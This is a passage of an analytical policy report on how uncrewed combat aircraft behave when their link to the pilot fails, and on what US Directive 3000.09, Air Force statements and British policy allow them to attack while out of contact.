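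DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), which tested how a team of aircraft carries on without its human commander. Its stated aim was for one person to supervise several aircraft as they found, identified and attacked targets under established rules of engagement (DARPA, *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2018). The table's figures for the first test come from GovConWire.

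| Test | Real aircraft | Simulated aircraft | What the aircraft had to cope with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-phase flights, reported in January 2018 | 2 | 4 | No satellite navigation, lost teammates, unexpected threats |
| Three-week series, reported in November 2018 | Up to 6 | Up to 24 | No communications or satellite navigation for extended periods |
| Final demonstration, February 2019 | 6 | Up to 14 | No communications or satellite navigation at times |

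In the three-week series, a human commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first. When communications degraded or failed, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and continued without human direction, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). They shared information using few messages, divided the objectives, and searched for and engaged both planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences. The final demonstration included four runs of a similar test. Previously, an aircraft that lost contact with its operators would revert to its last programmed mission (DARPA, 2019).

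CODE is good evidence that a lost link doesn't have to end a team's mission. But DARPA didn't say how many targets the aircraft found, how often they failed or how long each loss of communication lasted. The real aircraft were also small RQ-23 Tigersharks, which flew at about a tenth of the speed of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so they had about ten times as long to exchange messages while covering a given distance. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match, but that doesn't remove the advantage. CODE was also designed for targets on land and at sea, which move much more slowly than fighters.

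### When the pilot comes back

Regaining the link can be dangerous too. In 2023, a Reaper lost its command link as it touched down at Creech Air Force Base, and automatically began to climb. The crew didn't check their throttle and pitch settings while the link was down. Four seconds after the link returned, the aircraft stalled and then hit the runway, according to a U.S. Air Force accident report. The old settings had apparently taken effect as soon as the aircraft reconnected.

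The equivalent danger for a CCA is an old order waiting to be sent. Suppose the pilot orders C to search the middle of the patrol area, but the message doesn't get through, and meanwhile the stand-in gives the middle to B. If the F-22's radio delivers the old order when the link returns and C obeys it, two aircraft will search the middle and C's own area will go unsearched.

To avoid this, the CCAs should report before they accept new tasks. Each would send its current task, fuel, weapons and the number of the last order it received. The software would delete expired orders and show the pilot any remaining orders that conflict with what the team is doing. The pilot's decision would then replace the stand-in's. If another controller has taken over in the meantime, that person should formally hand the CCAs back.

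A CCA should obey "hold fire" and "come home" immediately, even if the order is old. Obeying an outdated order usually does less harm than ignoring a valid one, although a CCA that leaves because of an old recall could expose the F-22.

If the pilot needs 20 seconds to understand what each CCA is doing, catching up with all three takes a minute, and the CCAs should continue their current tasks during that minute. The software should wait for several messages in a row before treating the link as restored. Otherwise, a CCA on its way home might turn around every time a single message gets through.

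### When the fallback plan fails

All of this depends on the stored plan, which can also fail. In another 2016 Predator crash, a computer fault probably corrupted the emergency mission, and the aircraft headed for the wrong waypoint and altitude before it hit the ground, according to a U.S. Air Force report. In 2017, a Predator lost its link and disappeared. Its crew had other aircraft and radar stations search along its emergency route, but nobody ever found it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*.

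The loss of a Russian S-70 Okhotnik over Ukraine on 5 October 2024 may be another example, but much less is certain about it. The S-70 is a stealthy uncrewed jet that weighs more than 20 tonnes and is meant to work with the Su-57 fighter. Ukrainian forces claimed that day to have shot down a Russian fighter, as ABC News reported in *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*, but the wreckage showed that the aircraft was an S-70.

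| Question | What is established | What people inferred or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| What crashed, and where? | An S-70, near Kostyantynivka in Ukrainian-held territory | It was one of the more advanced prototypes |
| What shot it down? | Video appears to show another jet firing at close range | The other jet was a Russian Su-57 |
| What was it doing? | Photographs show what looks like part of a glide bomb in the wreckage | It was on a combat mission, or a test in combat conditions |
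| What went wrong? | Neither government had explained officially when the first detailed reports appeared | It malfunctioned, or its operators lost control, possibly because of jamming |
| Why shoot it down? | No official explanation | To keep it out of Ukrainian hands, or for safety |

Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, traces the malfunction story to unnamed Russian officials and notes that the video doesn't clearly identify the other jet. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* attributes the claims of lost control and jamming to analysts. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) says that the S-70 "flew uncontrolled" into Ukrainian territory, but acknowledges speculation about the cause.

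Even if the operators lost control, the datalink may not have been the cause. The navigation system or flight computer could have failed, or a stored plan could have sent the aircraft the wrong way. If the link alone had failed, a working return-to-base plan should have turned the S-70 around. The public accounts don't show whether it had one.

One analyst told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground base. If so, a nearby fighter didn't prevent the loss, which would weaken the Air Force's argument for keeping CCAs close to crewed aircraft.

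Shooting down a stray drone is a normal last resort, and the United States has done it several times, according to The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024). It requires a fighter close enough to catch the drone and, in the S-70's case, a pilot willing to fly through enemy air defences. If Russia wanted to keep the S-70's technology secret, it acted too late, because the wreckage fell 16 to 20 kilometres behind the front line and Ukrainian forces soon recovered large pieces.

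## May an uncrewed aircraft attack when the pilot cannot be reached?

American policy allows an uncrewed aircraft to attack when its pilot cannot be reached if a human selected the target before the link failed. The policy doesn't ban uncrewed aircraft from selecting targets themselves, but a weapon designed to do so normally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials. The Air Force has promised stricter control than the policy requires, stating that only a human operator may decide to release a CCA's weapons.

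### What matters is who selects the target

The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This category includes weapons that an operator can override, so a CCA with a human on the loop counts as autonomous.

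As long as the operator chooses the target, the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected targets, decide when to fire and guide the missile.

A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class of target or a particular model of aircraft. A CCA that the pilot orders to attack "those four fighters" is therefore acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot orders it to attack any hostile fighter in the patrol area, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though a human gave the order.

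Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists this as a myth about the policy, and the directive's wording supports him. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack.

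An autonomous weapon usually has to pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before it enters service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

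A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This could conflict with the Air Force's plans to update mission autonomy quickly and buy it from several companies. The directive doesn't specify how large a software change has to be to require another review.

### The rule for lost communications has gone

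The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would engage only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected. The 2023 version does not include this rule.

The change matters less than it appears to, because the old rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition are still meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. But the old rule required engineers to design for a failed link, whereas the definition only describes what the weapon is "intended" to do.

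A more general rule still requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing, so a CCA that can't reach any operator must end the attack.

The directive also lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, sees this list as recognition of these weapons' risks. But under the same definition, reducing failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore expects commanders to accept some risk of a mistaken attack to carry out their missions.

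### Is the 2023 version still in force?

The directive still appears to be in force, although a replacement is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the update was due by 3 September. No new version has become public.

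The Pentagon may have changed its policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter of the doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The chapter suggests that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. It discusses future targeting and doesn't authorize CCAs to fire.

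The new directive could also change the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them instead of starting again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would suit a team in which one CCA identifies a contact, software on a second assigns the attack and a third fires, because officials who reviewed each aircraft separately could miss mistakes that arise only when the three work together.

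### The Air Force's promise and British policy

The Air Force announced in July 2026 that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". If "autonomously" means the same there as in the directive, the Air Force has ruled out something the Pentagon would allow after review. But an announcement is easier to change than a directive. The announcement also leaves unclear whether a human must decide just before the launch or can decide earlier, before the link fails.

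British policy depends more on the circumstances. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which it accepted could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. Under this policy, an uncrewed aircraft could attack while its pilot was unreachable, provided the limits were tight enough for the situation. The policy doesn't specify how tight they must be, and in 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

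Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. The protocol requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. It is unclear how this applies if only software could detect that.

### Three cases from the imagined patrol

The table assumes the CCA has lost contact with every authorised controller. In all three cases, the attack must also comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a commander's instructions on when force is allowed).

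| Situation | Directive 3000.09 | The Air Force's statement | British policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot approved this contact before the link failed | Allowed for a semi-autonomous weapon | Probably allowed, since a human has decided | Allowed in principle |
| The pilot approved a class of target in an area | Allowed only for an autonomous weapon, usually after senior review | Ruled out if "autonomously" has the directive's meaning | Possible if the limits suit the situation |
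| A new contact appears that no approval covers | Not allowed for a semi-autonomous weapon; an autonomous one would need orders that cover it | Ruled out | Ruled out unless limits set in advance cover it |

Suppose the pilot orders CCA A to attack the fast contact, and the link fails five seconds later. If A has tracked the contact continuously, it is still attacking the target the pilot chose. Any guided missile that steers itself after launch works in much the same way.

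It is less clear what A may do if it loses track of the contact. In 30 seconds, a jet flying at 300 metres a second could be anywhere in a circle of about 250 square kilometres. If A then finds an aircraft in that circle, its software has to determine whether it is the contact. The directive addresses a similar problem with missiles that find their target after launch. Crews must use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the targets an operator selected. By the same reasoning, A should attack only if the aircraft it has found could not plausibly be a different one, but the directive doesn't state this rule for the aircraft that carries the missile.

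The approval may also be out of date even if A is tracking the right aircraft. The contact may have crossed the border, or a friendly jet may have flown close to the contact. A can detect a border crossing and call off the attack, but it may not detect the friendly jet.

It is also unclear whether the CCA may fire again after a miss. Under the directive, the pilot has already selected the target, so a second shot seems to be allowed. The Air Force's statement is about the decision to release a weapon, which could mean that each missile needs its own decision. The pilot could avoid the problem by specifying in the original order how many missiles the CCA may fire.

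Suppose the pilot approved a class of target, such as any hostile fighter that enters the area in the next ten minutes, and a fighter arrives after the link has failed. The CCA's software then selects the target, so the Air Force still needs the senior reviews even though a pilot set the area, the time and the type of target.

The Pentagon doesn't usually announce the results of these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether any CCA has passed one. Pilots aren't allowed to give such an order to a CCA that hasn't passed unless an exemption or a waiver applies. Officials should consider the targets, the environment and the enemy's likely countermeasures before approving a CCA, so an approval for fighting over open sea wouldn't necessarily cover a patrol near a busy air route.

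Suppose a third contact, a slow aircraft that might be an enemy surveillance drone, arrives after the link has failed. The pilot authorised attacks only on fighters. A semi-autonomous CCA can't attack the contact because no one has selected it as a target. An autonomous CCA would go beyond its operator's intent if it attacked. Either CCA can still track the contact and take the report back into radio range.

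If the new contact is a hostile fighter and the pilot had approved that class, the CCA already has permission to attack. When a contact appears therefore matters less than whether an earlier order covers it. The hardest case is a contact that no order covers but that fires on the CCA.

### Does holding fire reward jamming?

The simplest policy is to lock the weapons whenever the link fails. Critics object that this, like sending the CCAs home, lets an enemy disarm them just by jamming the link. Kendall, then the Air Force Secretary, made a broader argument when he told the New York Times in 2023 that leaving individual decisions to machines could be the difference between winning and losing, and that opponents who did so would have a huge advantage over a country that refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* similarly reports that some senior military leaders think the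 United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

The argument about jamming is strongest when the fight is short and depends on the CCAs' missiles, because an enemy then has to break the link for only the minute or two when the missiles are needed. A commander who expects this may keep the CCAs close to the fighters, which gives up much of the benefit of sending them ahead.

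A CCA that is holding fire can still search, share tracks with other CCAs and draw the enemy's fire. It may also be able to restore the link by flying back towards the F-22, but this gives the enemy time. The 20-kilometre detour in the earlier example takes 160 seconds there and back, and a contact flying at 300 metres a second can cover 48 kilometres in that time.

A jammer's powerful transmissions also make it easier to find. The pilot could approve a known jammer as a target before losing contact with the CCAs, which could then attack it like any other approved target. This would make jamming more dangerous for the enemy without requiring the CCAs to choose their own targets.

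Letting the CCAs fire when the link is down can also reward jamming. If they may attack anything that looks like a hostile fighter, the enemy can jam the link and send six cheap decoys to use up their six missiles. With a working link, the pilot might spot the trick after the first shot and order them to hold fire.

Kendall's argument therefore shows that locking the weapons is a military disadvantage, but not that it is always worse than letting software choose the targets. To compare the two, the Air Force would have to run the same jammed battles under both rules and count missed opportunities, wasted missiles and attacks on the wrong aircraft, and no such comparison is public.

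### When an earlier permission no longer fits

Prior authorisation keeps the CCAs useful during jamming, but a permission can go out of date even if the software works as designed. Suppose the software recognises 99% of hostile fighters and mistakes 1% of other aircraft for hostile fighters. The table shows what happens if the mix of aircraft in the area changes after the pilot gives permission.

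| Among 100 aircraft entering the area | When the pilot gives permission | Later in the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile fighters | 90 | 1 |
| Other aircraft | 10 | 99 |
| Hostile fighters that the software labels hostile | 89.1 | 0.99 |
| Other aircraft that the software labels hostile | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong | About 0.1% | 50% |

The software is as accurate as before, but half of its "hostile" labels are now wrong, because the enemy has withdrawn and airliners are crossing the area to avoid fighting elsewhere. A pilot with a working link might learn about the airliners and cancel the permission, but a CCA that has lost its link would continue to act on it.

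Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and has written a commentary on the current version (2023). In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that people can adapt to situations the designers didn't foresee, and that an autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. By his reasoning, the danger depends partly on how much damage the weapon can do before a human steps in. Three CCAs carrying six missiles between them can make at most six wrong shots, and limiting each aircraft to one missile during a lost link would halve that. Such a limit would make a disaster smaller but wouldn't prevent one, since a single missile can destroy an airliner.

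Defenders of prior authorisation can reply that militaries already use weapons on these terms. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after someone has chosen its target, but the target is usually a building or other fixed object, so only its surroundings are likely to change. Israel's Harpy is a closer comparison, because it circles over an area and dives on enemy radars that it detects. An air-defence radar sends out a distinctive signal, though, and few civilian objects resemble it. A fighter that has turned off its radar is harder to tell from other aircraft.

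These examples support prior authorisation when the target is easy to recognise and the surroundings are unlikely to change. The case is much stronger for a ten-second-old order to attack a contact that the CCA is still tracking than for a ten-minute permission to attack near an air route. Limits on the target class, such as a minimum speed that rules out airliners, make mistakes less likely, but a CCA that follows them would still count as an autonomous weapon.

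The argument about changed situations also applies to some extent when the link works. A pilot who has 7.5 seconds per decision and a picture that is thirty seconds old may approve an attack that no longer makes sense. But the pilot can at least receive a warning and try to cancel the attack, which is impossible once the link has failed.

A stored permission to attack that takes effect only when the link fails would be dangerous. On the unreliable link in the earlier example, a CCA that unlocked its weapons after three missed messages would do so about 50 times in one patrol. A turn or a hill could also unlock them by blocking the signal. It would be safer to use the same target, area and expiry time whether or not the link works, so that losing contact never gives a CCA more freedom to attack.

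### Self-defence only

One compromise is to let a CCA that is out of contact fire only when something attacks it. The 2023 directive makes such a weapon easier to introduce by exempting operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel" targets (equipment, not people). Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the exemption had made it easier to develop armed robots.

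The exemption might not apply to a CCA that has lost its link. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that an operator can intervene and stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. The directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, but a pilot whose messages don't arrive can't stop the attack. The Air Force could argue that the design meets the definition because it allows supervision when the link works. Critics could answer that the word "supervised" then means nothing when the link is lost, which is the situation at issue. It is also unclear whether a fighter with a pilot inside counts as a materiel target, though an incoming missile clearly does.

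The exemption only removes the need for a senior review. A CCA's permission to shoot still depends on its orders and the rules of engagement.

Self-defence also depends on recognising an attack. If the CCA treats any fighter flying straight at it as an attacker, it might shoot at a neutral country's jet that has come to identify it near the border. Waiting until the CCA detects a missile launch reduces that risk but leaves little time to respond. A missile launched from 40 kilometres away that averages 1,000 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds. The CCA's return shot may take almost as long, so it could destroy the attacker too late to save the CCA. But the shot might make the attacker turn away before it has finished guiding its missile.

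Mistakes in self-defence can kill friendly crews. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard, after the system classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery. The battery's human operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's inquiry found that they had a poorer picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still in transit. A CCA acting on the same classification, with the same information missing, would probably have fired too.

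The Patriot crew also had their own lives to protect. A CCA has nobody aboard, so self-defence is a weak reason to let it fire when it cannot reach its pilot.

Defending the F-22 is a stronger reason to attack, because the pilot could die if a CCA holds fire when it sees a missile heading for the F-22 and has a realistic chance of stopping it. The directive separately exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms from urgent or overwhelming attacks, including defence over a network. But without a link, the CCA may not know where the F-22 is or whether the missile is heading for it.
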